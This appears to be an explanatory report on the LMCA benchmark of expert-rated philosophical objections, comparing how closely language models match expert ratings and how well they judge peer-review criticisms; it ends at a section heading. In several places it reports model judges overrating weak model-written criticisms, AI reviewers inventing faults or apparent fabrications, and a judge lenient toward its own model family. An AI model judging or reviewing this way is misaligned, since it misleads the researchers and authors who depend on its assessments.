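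To measure agreement more carefully, the researchers randomly chose 52 objections to 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Alexander Kastner rated all 52, while Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Finnveden the first 23. Cooper didn't know which objections were in the test. The raters then discussed their scores for 7 to 8 hours over two meetings, and also in writing. Their instructions were to change a score only in response to a reason, not just because others disagreed.

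The researchers compared each person's ratings with the average of everyone's final ratings, using a measure that combines the gaps on all the dimensions and gives half the weight to the overall score. The raters were between 0.081 and 0.127 away from that average before the discussion, and between 0.058 and 0.069 away afterwards. These gaps look a little smaller than they are because the average includes each rater's own final scores.

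The experts agreed more closely on which of two objections to a position was better. Cooper and colleagues measured this by counting wrongly ordered pairs, weighting each by the gap between the two ratings. The experts' first ratings had an error of 0.007 to 0.024 on the test set, compared with 0.173 for random ratings on the full dataset. The comparison is rough because the test set is small and may have been easier or harder than the rest.

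### Where the experts still disagreed

Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to a gap of 0.3 or less between any two raters. A gap of 0.3 is still large on a scale from 0 to 1, especially when the average overall score in the dataset is only a little above 0.3. The raters found scores near the ends of the scale easier to justify. They could usually find the reason when they disagreed about whether a strength was 0.01 or 0.1, but they sometimes found no concrete reason for their different scores in the middle of the scale.

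The raters largely agreed on the strength of one objection even though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This directly supports the thesis that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions, but it is a single case.

Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In one, the raters found each other's interpretations implausible. Another concerned the position that a lack of money doesn't make anyone less free. On this view, only active interference by other people restricts freedom, and poverty merely stops people from using the freedom they have.

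The objector compares two people without legs. One was born that way, and a government that picks victims arbitrarily removed the other's legs soon after birth. Both live under the same constraint, so it seems odd to say that only the first is free to walk. The objector concludes that freedom depends on a person's situation and not on how that situation came about.

All four raters gave this objection a centrality of 1. Their overall scores were 0.35 from Cooper, 0.70 each from Kastner and Nguyen, and 0.78 from Oesterheld. The scores differed because the raters disagreed about how convincing the comparison was. Cooper gave it a strength of 0.30, while the others gave it between 0.70 and 0.83. Raters were supposed to combine their own intuition with a guess about what most people would find intuitive, but someone who doesn't share the objector's reaction can still rate the comparison much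 lower. People who already think that only interference restricts freedom will probably find the comparison weaker, so their ratings of the argument will partly reflect their view of its conclusion.

The third position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. The objector replied that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether the position already took this point into account, because anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it overrides people's choices. One could answer that knowing this doesn't justify it, and the position includes no argument that equality should outweigh choice.

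For some objections, raters had trouble deciding how much background knowledge to assume. For example, one position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The objection appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is bad only if it is bad for somebody in particular. The chosen child would not otherwise have existed, so it is hard to say that the choice harmed them. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers have raised serious problems for person-affecting views. A rater who takes those problems into account will give the objection a lower score than one who doesn't. The raters tried to assume a moderate amount of background knowledge but didn't always agree on how much that was.

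Cooper and colleagues found that such clashes of intuition and conclusion caused much less disagreement than differences of interpretation did. This is mildly encouraging for their approach, since clearer position texts would reduce those differences.

### One main rater

Cooper rated 946 of the 951 objections in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the 2026 version, so a test against these ratings may mostly measure agreement with one person. On the freedom objection, for example, a judge that answered 0.70 would match two of the four experts exactly and be close to a third, but it would be 0.35 away from Cooper.

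Based on the published totals, at most about 35% of the objections in the 2026 version of the dataset have scores from two or more people. Of its 2,140 ratings, at most 695 can come from anyone but Cooper. The 52 test objections account for 222 of those, and the 16 objections that she didn't rate account for at least 16 more. The 35% figure assumes that each remaining rating went to a different objection.

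Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports how well models' scores correlate with the average of the experts' overall ratings. Only one expert rated most of the objections, so averaging can't help much. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models on 747 human-written objections from the dataset, using the same reference rater for all of them.

The agreement checks partly answer this worry. On the combined measure used in the test, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139 on the 209 objections that both had scored. The average difference was 0.151 for Nguyen on 103 objections and 0.159 for Kastner on 127. GPT-5, the best model in the 2025 paper, differed by 0.20 to 0.21 on the same objections. If Cooper's ratings mainly reflected personal taste, it would be hard to explain why three other people came closer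 to them than the model did.

Some of Cooper's errors also seem to have been slips. Her first ratings in the test were 0.123 away from the group's final average. When she rechecked them, before any discussion, the difference fell to 0.077. She had model judgments available while rechecking, but thought they helped much less than the rechecking itself. Rechecking more of the dataset would therefore probably improve it, even without new raters.

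The checks are weaker evidence about whether other philosophers would agree. Four of the six raters wrote the 2025 paper, and all six used the same detailed rubric, which settles questions that outsiders might answer differently, such as how much an appeal to authority is worth. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets, found that they often give little information about their raters and draw on too narrow a range of people. LMCA at least names its raters. But six people are too few to represent the range of philosophical opinion, and Cooper and colleagues accept that a different group might have produced different results. Outsiders must also request access to the dataset, which makes independent checks harder.

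Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that the best possible judge would reach a correlation of about 0.85 with the ratings. The similar estimate for IBM's larger crowd-rated collection, in which ten workers rated each argument, was about 0.77. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a collection with a wider spread of quality tends to give higher correlations. Still, one careful expert with a rubric seems to rate at least as consistently as ten quick readers together. Random errors in Cooper's ratings matter little when researchers compare models' average scores, because they largely cancel out over hundreds of objections. However, a model that shares her settled views on what counts as a good objection will score higher than an equally good judge of arguments that doesn't.

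## How closely models match the expert ratings

A model can rank two objections in the same order as the experts and still score both far too high. Cooper and colleagues therefore use two measures of error, one for the order of a model's ratings and one for their distance from the experts' ratings.

### Order and distance

The weighted pairwise ranking error uses only the overall scores and compares only objections to the same position. For each pair of objections, the loss is zero if the model puts them in the same order as the expert, the gap between the expert's two scores if it reverses them, and half that gap if it scores them equally. The error for a position is the average loss over all its pairs, and the model's error on the dataset is the average over positions.

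Suppose an expert rates three objections 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Expert's gap | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.6 | Reversed | 0.6 |
| First and third | 0.8 | Correct | 0 |
| Second and third | 0.2 | Correct | 0 |

The error is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. Guessing would lose half of each gap on average, giving an error of (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.27. The model got two of the three pairs right but did only a little better than guessing, because it ranked the one clearly good objection below a weaker one. If it had reversed the second and third objections instead, its error would have been only 0.07.

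The weighting makes sense because the experts' ratings are imprecise. A gap of 0.02 between two scores may be noise, so disagreeing about it should add little to a model's error. But the weighting also makes the error depend on how far apart the experts' scores are, so errors on different sets of objections aren't strictly comparable.

The measure also depends only on the order of the ratings. A model that rated the three objections 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 would have an error of zero, even though two poor objections received excellent scores.

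Squared error, the average of the squared differences between two sets of ratings, would catch this, but an unreliable judge can lower its squared error by keeping its scores near the middle. Suppose the experts gave only 0s and 1s, and a judge could tell which was right 80% of the time. If it answered 0 or 1, its squared error would be 0.2. If it answered 0.2 or 0.8 instead, its squared error would fall to 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, although it would be no better at telling good objections from bad ones.

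Squared error also depends on how close a judge's average score is to the dataset's average, which is a little over 0.3. In 2025, only a few of the leading models had a lower squared error than a judge that gave every objection that average score. A judge that gave every objection 0.6 would have a much higher squared error, even though neither judge distinguishes strong objections from weak ones.

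Cooper and colleagues' second measure is a weighted average of the differences between the model's ratings and the expert's:

distance = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the size of the difference on that item. If the expert gave the objection a clarity score below 0.5, only the differences in clarity and overall score count, with equal weight, because an expert who can't tell what an objection means can't reliably judge how strong it is.

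This measure also works for positions with only one objection. It is more relevant when the score itself matters, for example when a researcher wants to know whether a model has written a strong objection. But like squared error, it penalises a model whose scores are generally too high or too low, even if it ranks the objections correctly.

### The models of 2025

Cooper and colleagues tested about 40 models in 2025, using a short set of instructions with no examples. The table shows some of the results. The ranking errors are calculated from 856 pairs of objections to 255 positions, and the distances are calculated from 933 objections.

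| Judge | Ranking error | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.242 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |
| Random ratings | 0.173 | not reported |

Random ratings lose half of the gap on average, so their error of 0.173 implies an average gap of about 0.35. GPT-5 lost 23% of that gap, which means it was right in about 77% of comparisons, weighting each comparison by its gap. GPT-4o lost 42%. Two small models, GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better than random ratings, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did barely better, with an error of 0.171.

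The 95% margins of error for the ranking errors are mostly around 0.02 either way. GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 could therefore easily be chance, but its lead over GPT-4o could not.

Newer models generally matched the expert ratings more closely than older ones from the same company, and larger models more closely than smaller ones. The researchers had wondered whether more capable models might be worse judges. Developers train models partly to please users, which could make them too lenient toward bad arguments, and safety training could make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. Any harm from this training was too small to cancel the gains from general ability.

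Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the objections better than GPT-5 nano did, but its ratings were further from the expert's, probably because they were generally too high or too low. Flash would therefore have been the better choice for picking the best of several objections, and nano for judging whether a single objection was good.

Even GPT-5's ratings were further from the experts' ratings than the experts' were from each other. GPT-5's ratings were 28% to 50% further from Cooper's first ratings than were those of the three colleagues who had rated the same objections.

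Part of GPT-5's distance came from mistakes in Cooper's first ratings. On the 52 objections that several experts rated and then discussed, GPT-5 was 0.206 away from her first ratings, but a judge that gave exactly the group's final average scores would still have been 0.126 away. Measured against the group's final average, GPT-5's distance was 0.169, while the experts' own first ratings were 0.081 to 0.127 away. GPT-5 therefore did worse than all six experts, though not much worse than the weakest. There were too few objections to compare GPT-5 with the experts on ranking error, which was 0.068 for GPT-5, plus or minus 0.07.

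Models may do somewhat worse on this dataset than they would on ordinary objections, because it includes many objections on which the best model judges had disagreed, and at least one of those judges must have been wrong each time.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One of Claude Opus 4's largest errors concerned a short argument about morality. Many philosophers accept David Hume's point that no claim about what ought to be follows from claims that are only about what is. One position in LMCA offers a counterexample, with characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

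1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, in other words that he ought to.
2. Everything that Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is deductively valid. According to the position, both premises merely describe facts, one about what Aunt Dahlia believes and the other about whether her beliefs are true. If so, the argument derives an "ought" from an "is".

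The objection Opus 4 misjudged accepts that the argument is valid but denies that it bridges the is-ought gap, because the first premise already contains an "ought". Oesterheld and Cooper gave the objection an overall score of 0.00, and Nguyen gave it 0.05. Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

The objection fails because "ought" appears only inside a report of what somebody believes. An atheist can agree that the Pope believes in God without accepting that God exists. Likewise, someone who thinks that nobody ever ought to do anything can agree that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The first premise is a plain fact about her opinions, as the position holds.

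The problem is the second premise. The atheist can't add that everything the Pope believes is true, because that would include the belief in God. Similarly, anyone who says that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true is committed to saying that Bertie ought to do whatever she believes he ought to do, which is a moral claim. Another objection in the dataset makes this point, and the three experts gave it overall scores between 0.95 and 1.00.

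Opus 4 scored the failed objection one rubric dimension at a time. It gave a centrality of 1.0, as the experts did, because the position fails if a premise contains a hidden moral claim. On strength, it correctly noted that the first premise describes a belief, which should have been enough to reject the objection. But it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", called this a well-known fallacy and gave a strength of 0.9. Having accepted the objection, it also gave it full marks for correctness, where Cooper gave 0.

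One plausible explanation is that Opus 4 matched the objection to a familiar kind without checking whether it applied. Accusing an argument of hiding an "ought" in its premises is a standard response to attempts to get around Hume's point, and it would be correct here if aimed at the second premise. The experts also evidently accept the objection's conclusion that the argument fails to bridge the gap. A rater who agrees with that conclusion and recognises the style of argument could easily miss that the reason given is wrong.

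The error also shows how the two measures differ. Opus 4 matched Cooper on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, so its distance from her ratings was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73, about three times its average. But if Opus 4 had rated the good objection above 0.9, the ranking error for that pair would have been zero.

Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking much. They found that adding examples to the instructions could make models reason much more thoroughly, which prevented some of these errors but not all.

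### Reasoning before rating

If models fail because they think too little, more reasoning should help. Many recent models can work through a problem at length before answering, which developers call "thinking" or "reasoning". In 2025 Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of judges. Each pair consisted of a model with thinking and the same model, or a closely related one, without it.

Thinking reduced the ranking error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The largest reduction was 0.015, for a small Mistral model, and the largest increase was 0.014, for Claude Sonnet 4. The average reduction across all ten pairs was only about 0.001. The researchers' best guess is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

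In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compared ratings that models gave immediately with ratings that they gave after writing out their reasoning. The ranking errors were:

| Model | Immediate rating | After written reasoning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 | 23% |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 | 8% |

These results are consistent with the earlier ones because the two experiments compared different things. The 2025 instructions told every model to think step by step, so even the models without thinking reasoned in writing before they gave a score. That experiment tested whether a further stage of thinking helps a model that already writes out its reasons, while the 2026 experiment tested whether written reasoning is better than none. A little reasoning could help while much more adds nothing, at least for the 2025 models.

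The experimenters also had to get the two models' immediate ratings in different ways. For Qwen, an open-weight model, they asked for a single digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. Probabilities of 60% for 7 and 40% for 2, for example, would give a rating of 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 2 = 5. For Opus 4.8, whose probabilities aren't available, they turned off thinking, asked for a number from 0 to 99 and averaged eight answers. For the ratings with reasoning, they averaged three answers.

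The researchers call this a small evaluation and give no margins of error. In the 2025 tests, a difference of 0.015 between two models would have been within the margin of error. Comparing two kinds of rating on the same objections is more precise, because an unusually hard set of objections affects both, but Qwen's improvement could still be due to chance.

The immediate ratings were surprisingly good. If random ratings would score about 0.17 on these objections, as they did in 2025, both models got nearly nine-tenths of their advantage over chance without writing any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore seems to add only a little overall. It may matter most for cases like Aunt Dahlia's, where the first impression is wrong, but only if the model uses it to check that impression instead of defending it.

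### Scores in August 2026

The public leaderboard for LMCA uses a third measure. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A score of 70 means a correlation of 0.70, not that the model was right about 70% of the objections. Like the ranking error, this measure doesn't penalise a model for rating everything too high by the same amount, but it also depends on how the model rates objections to different positions relative to each other. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would score about 85.

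The LMCA score makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which the same researchers published in August 2026. Two other tests contribute 20% each. One checks whether a model's stated probabilities and preferences are logically consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give a higher probability to two claims both being true than to the first being true. The other consists of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations where someone can predict a model's behaviour or where the model deals with copies of itself.

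Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The estimated ceiling is about 91, the score a model would get with 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

Opus 5's index score of 73.6 means it scored at least (73.6 − 40) / 0.6 = 56 on LMCA, even if it got perfect marks on the other two tests. Its actual LMCA score is probably a good deal higher, since even the best models were still well below the ceiling on consistency. They were also well below the ceiling on LMCA, but had almost reached it on decision theory, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly.

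Index scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024 and showed no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to approach their ceiling around August 2027, after which the dataset would be of little use for telling the best models apart. Ranking errors also point to progress, with Opus 4.8's error of 0.050 in 2026 well below GPT-5's 0.080 in 2025, though part of the difference may come from averaging three ratings and using different objections.

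General ability predicted these scores less reliably than it had in 2025. Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. Fable 5's score includes some answers from Opus 5, which the researchers had to use wherever Fable 5 refused to respond.

### Who wrote the objection

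A judge could also score well without assessing the arguments, because the weak objections in LMCA are disproportionately model-written and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong.

A made-up example shows how much this could be worth. In the 2025 version of the dataset, models had written about half of the objections. Suppose these had an average rating of 0.2, the rest had an average of 0.45, and ratings within each half had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 0.3. Now imagine a judge that looks only at who wrote an objection and answers 0.2 or 0.45. The two averages are each 0.125 from the midpoint, so the judge's correlation with the experts would be:

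√(0.125² / (0.125² + 0.3²)) ≈ 0.38

A judge that hadn't considered any of the arguments would then get an LMCA score of 38. If the averages were 0.1 and 0.55, it would score 60. The ranking error has the same weakness whenever two objections to the same position come from different kinds of author.

The experts could often recognise a model's style, which may have made them slightly harsher. If so, a judge with the same bias would match their ratings better than a fair judge would.

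A model can benefit from any of this only if it favours the right style. The instructions in the 2025 tests contained no rated examples, so the models couldn't have learned from them that model-written objections tend to be weak. A general preference for long, careful-looking text would have helped with the researchers' own objections. But a preference for the way models write would have lowered a model's score, and Qwen 3.6-27B, for example, rated weak objections more generously when a model had written them.

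The risk is greater for a judge trained on LMCA's ratings, because it can learn to lower its ratings of model-written objections for their style as well as their faults. Calculating the judge's error on model-written objections alone could test for this, since recognising that a model wrote the text wouldn't help it there.

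## Where models rate weak objections too highly

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) trained Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA's ratings and closely examined how it scored the weakest objections, those the expert had rated 0.1 or below. One of the paper's test sets contained 100 of these.

| Author | Weak objections | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
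|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| People | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

Before training, the model gave near-perfect scores to about 17 of the weak objections written by models and 4 of those written by people. If authorship made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time.

The averages are more worrying, because the expert gave all of these objections 0.1 or less. The model therefore overrated the human-written ones by at least 0.52 on average and the model-written ones by at least 0.62. A preference for model-written text could explain only a small part of this inflation, because most of it affected both groups.

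### Training the judge on single digits

LMCA contains many ratings but few written explanations, and experts find it much harder to write exemplary reasoning than to give a score. The researchers therefore trained Qwen to rate immediately, without writing out its reasoning first. Each rating is the average of the digits 0 to 9, weighted by the probability Qwen assigns to each digit.

If the model were trained only to get this average right, it could match an expert's mid-scale rating by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, as if the objection had to be either worthless or perfect. To prevent this, the researchers set a target probability for every digit, following a bell curve centered on the expert's rating. With a standard deviation of one digit, for example, an expert rating of 3 would give targets of about 40% for 3, 24% each for 2 and 4, and 5% each for 1 and 5.

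Training then adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy between the target probabilities (q) and its own (p):

loss = −(q₀ log p₀ + q₁ log p₁ + … + q₉ log p₉)

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the expert said 3 and the model favours 4, the loss is small, which is sensible because the expert's rating is itself uncertain. The loss is much larger if the model is confident in 9.

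The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained a separate version of the model on each training set. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Each version went through its training set three times.

All five versions ranked the test objections better than the untrained model did. Training closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of reasoning in writing, and their score for each objection was the average of three ratings.

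Three epochs of training were too few. The researchers tried twelve epochs on only one of the five splits, where the ranking error on new objections was 0.111 before training, 0.076 after three epochs and 0.053 after twelve, even though the longer run used 262 training objections instead of 343. The error halved even though the model reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly after twelve epochs, which often means that a model has memorised its examples and will do badly on new ones.

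The drop from 29% to zero in the table partly reflects a change of scale. LMCA's ratings are low on average, so a model trained on them learns to give fewer high scores. But the ranking error, which depends only on order, fell too, so the model must also have become better at telling objections apart. The researchers found that most of this gain came from recognising weak objections.

Some of the gain may come from learning Cooper's personal standards, since Qwen trained on hundreds of her ratings while the Claude models saw none. For example, a model could learn how little credit she gives to generic complaints without getting better at following arguments.

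### Style or selection

The researchers suggest two explanations for why weak model-written objections scored higher. The untrained model may have treated fluency or confidence as a sign of quality. Or the dataset may contain unusually deceptive examples, because Cooper and colleagues used model judges to help choose the model-written objections and deliberately included some that those judges had overrated.

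A made-up example shows that selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose models write 1,000 weak objections and an older judge overrates 100 of them. The dataset's builders keep those 100 and add 100 of the other 900. A new judge with no preference for model-written text also overrates 100 of the original 1,000, including 50 that the older judge overrated. In the finished dataset, the new judge will overrate those 50 and about 6 of the 100 added objections. That is 28% of the dataset, although the new judge overrates only 10% of weak objections in general.

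The researchers think the effect of selection was fairly weak, since nobody chose the objections to fool Qwen in particular. But the example only requires different judges to share many mistakes, which is plausible because large models' rankings of crowd-rated arguments matched each other much more closely than they matched people's.

The untrained model gave weak human-written objections an average of 0.62. Selection can't explain that average, because Cooper and colleagues used judges to filter only the model-written objections. The model may simply have been lenient, or it may have applied a gentler standard than LMCA's rubric, which gives almost no credit to points any author would already know.

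The researchers also tested both models on reworded objections. Both models gave these almost the same scores as the originals, and the trained model kept its advantage over the untrained one. Training therefore hadn't just taught the model to spot particular phrases. The results are also some evidence that the untrained model wasn't reacting to particular phrases when it overrated weak objections.

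However, a reworded objection can still be fluent, confident and full of technical terms, so the test doesn't show that the models ignored these features. A more informative test would rewrite weak model-written objections in the style of a hurried person and weak human-written ones in the style of a model, then check whether the two groups' scores swapped.

Translation into Mandarin changes the text more thoroughly. Most objections got similar scores in both languages, though with more variation, but on two of the five splits the trained model did worse in Mandarin than the untrained one. Too little training may be part of the reason. On the split with a longer training run, the Mandarin error fell from 0.098 to 0.084 after three epochs and to 0.055 after twelve. The overall reduction was 44%, compared with 52% in English, so most of what the model learned on that split doesn't seem to depend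 on English phrasing. It could still depend on something that translation preserves, such as an objection's length or number of points.

### Judging peer reviewers' criticisms

Researchers can test for the same error using peer reviews, whose criticisms were not chosen for their ability to fool a judge. Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, other scientists list its faults, and experts can check whether those faults are real.

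In *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024), Du, Wang and colleagues had 40 specialists in natural language processing (NLP) label every sentence in 380 human-written reviews of 100 papers. The specialists called a sentence deficient if, for example, it misread the paper, alleged a fault without evidence or offered nothing constructive. About 6% of the 11,376 sentences were deficient.

Du and colleagues then asked six models to find these sentences. The best result came from the 2024 version of Claude Opus, using two different prompts and counting a sentence if either answer flagged it. It found 42% of the deficient sentences, but only 17% of the sentences it flagged were deficient. Given 1,000 sentences, 63 of them deficient, it would find about 26, treat the other 37 as sound, and wrongly flag about 130 sound ones. Its F1 score was 22 out of 100, compared with about 12 for flagging everything.

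Newer models still do this poorly. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined Du and colleagues' labels with two other collections, giving 9,267 comments on 217 papers in NLP, machine learning and the natural sciences. They asked only whether a comment contained a factual error about the paper. For example, one reviewer complained that the authors had tested their method only on Gopher, a model outsiders couldn't use, but the appendix gave results for another model.

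GPT-5.5 read each paper and estimated the probability that a comment was correct. Song and colleagues measured how often it gave a randomly chosen correct comment a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. It did so 63% of the time for NLP, 67% for machine learning and 68% for the natural sciences; guessing would give 50%. When it couldn't reason before answering, its result for NLP fell to 49%. Reasoning seems to matter more here than for LMCA, perhaps because the model has to find the relevant passage in a long paper.

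Some of the models' apparent mistakes may be due to wrong expert labels. Song and colleagues examined a sample of the NLP errors that their system had missed and found the expert's label questionable in 40% of them, so the highest achievable score is below 100%.

Their system has a language model break each comment into up to six claims without seeing the paper. A much cheaper model then checks each claim against the paper, and the comment gets the score of its least plausible claim. The cheaper model did no better than chance when judging whole NLP comments, but reached 63% with this method, matching GPT-5.5 at about half the cost. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be working out what a comment asserts.

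Scoring a comment by its worst claim makes sense for finding factual errors but would be a poor way to judge argument strength. Under LMCA's rubric, a decisive objection remains decisive even if its author adds a false remark. As one might expect, the system fell behind GPT-5.5 when Song and colleagues also counted errors of judgment, such as raising an unimportant concern.

### Accepting what both experts reject

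For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked 45 scientists to assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals' reviewers had written some, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro had written the rest. Two scientists independently assessed 908 of the criticisms, and three newer models then judged the same ones.

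The models appeared to judge whether a criticism was correct about as well as the experts did. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the first expert 88% of the time, while the second expert did so 86% of the time and GPT-5.4 82%.

Nearly all the criticisms were correct, which makes high agreement easy. Both experts accepted 743 criticisms and both rejected 36. GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected 41 of the 743 (6%) and wrongly accepted 13 of the 36 (36%). It therefore matched the experts on 93% of these criticisms, while a judge that accepted every criticism would have matched them on 95%. GPT-5.4 was still more useful than such a judge, because it caught 23 of the 36 bad criticisms. Its kappa on these cases works out at about 0.43.

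Models wrote 10 of the 13 bad criticisms that GPT-5.4 accepted, and 37% of all the doubly assessed criticisms. If they also wrote 37% of the 36 bad ones, GPT-5.4 accepted about three-quarters of the bad criticisms by models and only about an eighth of those by people. The two rates would be equal only if models had written about 28 of the 36, which seems unlikely because the AI reviewers weren't wrong much more often than the human ones. The numbers are small, but they show the same pattern as Qwen's scores on LMCA, and here no judge had helped to choose the criticisms.

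Kim and colleagues think that GPT-5.4 gave too much credit to precise technical language. In one example, a paper's data showed only each component's share of a total. Shares can be misleading, because when one component grows, the others' shares shrink even if their amounts stay the same. An AI reviewer said this made the paper's estimates "mathematically impossible". GPT-5.4 accepted this criticism, but both experts rejected it because the paper's method deals with the problem.

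In contrast, a human reviewer wrote that several figures "are not referred to in the main text". GPT-5.4 rejected this objection because the text cites every figure, but both experts accepted it because they took the reviewer to mean that the authors hadn't properly discussed the figures.

Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.4 was also harsher on human reviewers, who had written 29 of the 41 good criticisms it rejected. The evidence for this is weaker, because people wrote 63% of all the criticisms, so we would expect about 26 of the 41 to be theirs without any bias. More often, GPT-5.4 rejected a good criticism because it found a partial answer in the paper and treated it as complete.

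The model judges also shared a standard that differed from the experts'. Any two models gave a criticism the same importance grade 85% to 89% of the time, but a model and an expert agreed only 54% to 65% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other 60% of the time.

### Invented and trivial faults

Writing weak criticisms and overrating them are separate failings. A model might write many bad criticisms but identify them as bad when asked to judge them, or write good ones but still tend to overrate bad ones.

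Earlier research on model critics mostly used material that is easier to check than peer reviews. Cooper and colleagues mention work by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 on critiques of summaries, and by McAleese and colleagues in 2024 on tasks such as programming. With a peer review, only an expert who knows the field can tell whether an alleged fault matters.

In a 2024 study, models wrote more weak criticism than people did. Du and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Claude Opus review 20 papers, and experts judged 14% of the sentences in the models' reviews deficient, compared with 6% in human-written reviews. Different experts labelled the two sets, so part of the gap may reflect different standards.

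Requests for work outside a paper's scope made up 30% of the models' deficient sentences but only 4% of the human reviewers'. A typical complaint was that a paper about pretrained models might not apply where such models are unavailable, which one could say about most NLP papers at the time. Human reviewers more often misunderstood the paper or overlooked something in it. The models made fewer such mistakes, largely because they said little that was specific.

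By 2026, models were making much more specific criticisms. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the AI reviewers could read each paper's supplementary files and computer code, and they sometimes found programming errors that the human reviewers had missed. Experts judged 82% to 86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 79% for the worst.

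The models did better on a stricter test, which required a criticism to be correct, important and well supported. GPT-5.2's criticisms passed 60% of the time, compared with 48% for the best human reviewers. The models were limited to five criticisms per paper, which may have helped by encouraging them to leave out minor points. The human reviewers had no limit, and one review contained 72 criticisms.

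A specific criticism can still be wrong. The experts left 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses, and 37 of these were about a reviewer claiming that a paper lacked something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of future air quality in China for not correcting a known bias in its pollution data, but the paper includes an equation for that correction and several lines explaining it. Another five comments were about misquotations or apparent fabrications.

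Experts pointed out exaggerated faults more often than invented ones. In 54 comments, they said that a reviewer had ignored the normal practice of a field, and in 46 they called its demands too harsh or outside the paper's scope. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out some of what an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The paper does leave this material out, but physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep it within the collaboration. The experts chose what to comment on, so these counts don't measure how often each problem occurred.

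A judge can also overestimate how much an objection matters. One AI reviewer objected that a battery paper reported efficiencies above 100%, and GPT-5.4 rated the objection significant because efficiency was one of the paper's main results. Both experts considered it insignificant, since readings slightly above 100% are a familiar measurement artefact in that field.

A model judge's leniency can hide how many model-written criticisms are weak. Kim and colleagues built an automatic benchmark in which a model judge replaces the experts. The table compares the share of each reviewer's criticisms that passed the strict test, on nearly the same papers.

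| AI reviewer | Passed according to experts | Passed according to the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50% | 53% |

The judge's instructions probably explain some of the difference. It was to call a criticism significant if fixing the problem would genuinely improve the paper, and to reserve the middle grade for matters such as typos and style. But a more lenient standard should have raised all three scores substantially, and Gemini's hardly changed. The judge may have found GPT-5.2's way of presenting evidence especially convincing, or used similar criteria for what matters. Kim and colleagues advise caution when the judge and the reviewer come from the same model family. A developer relying on the benchmark would conclude that about one in nine of GPT-5.2's criticisms was inadequate, while the experts judged four in ten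 inadequate.

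## When the presentation changes and the reasons do not

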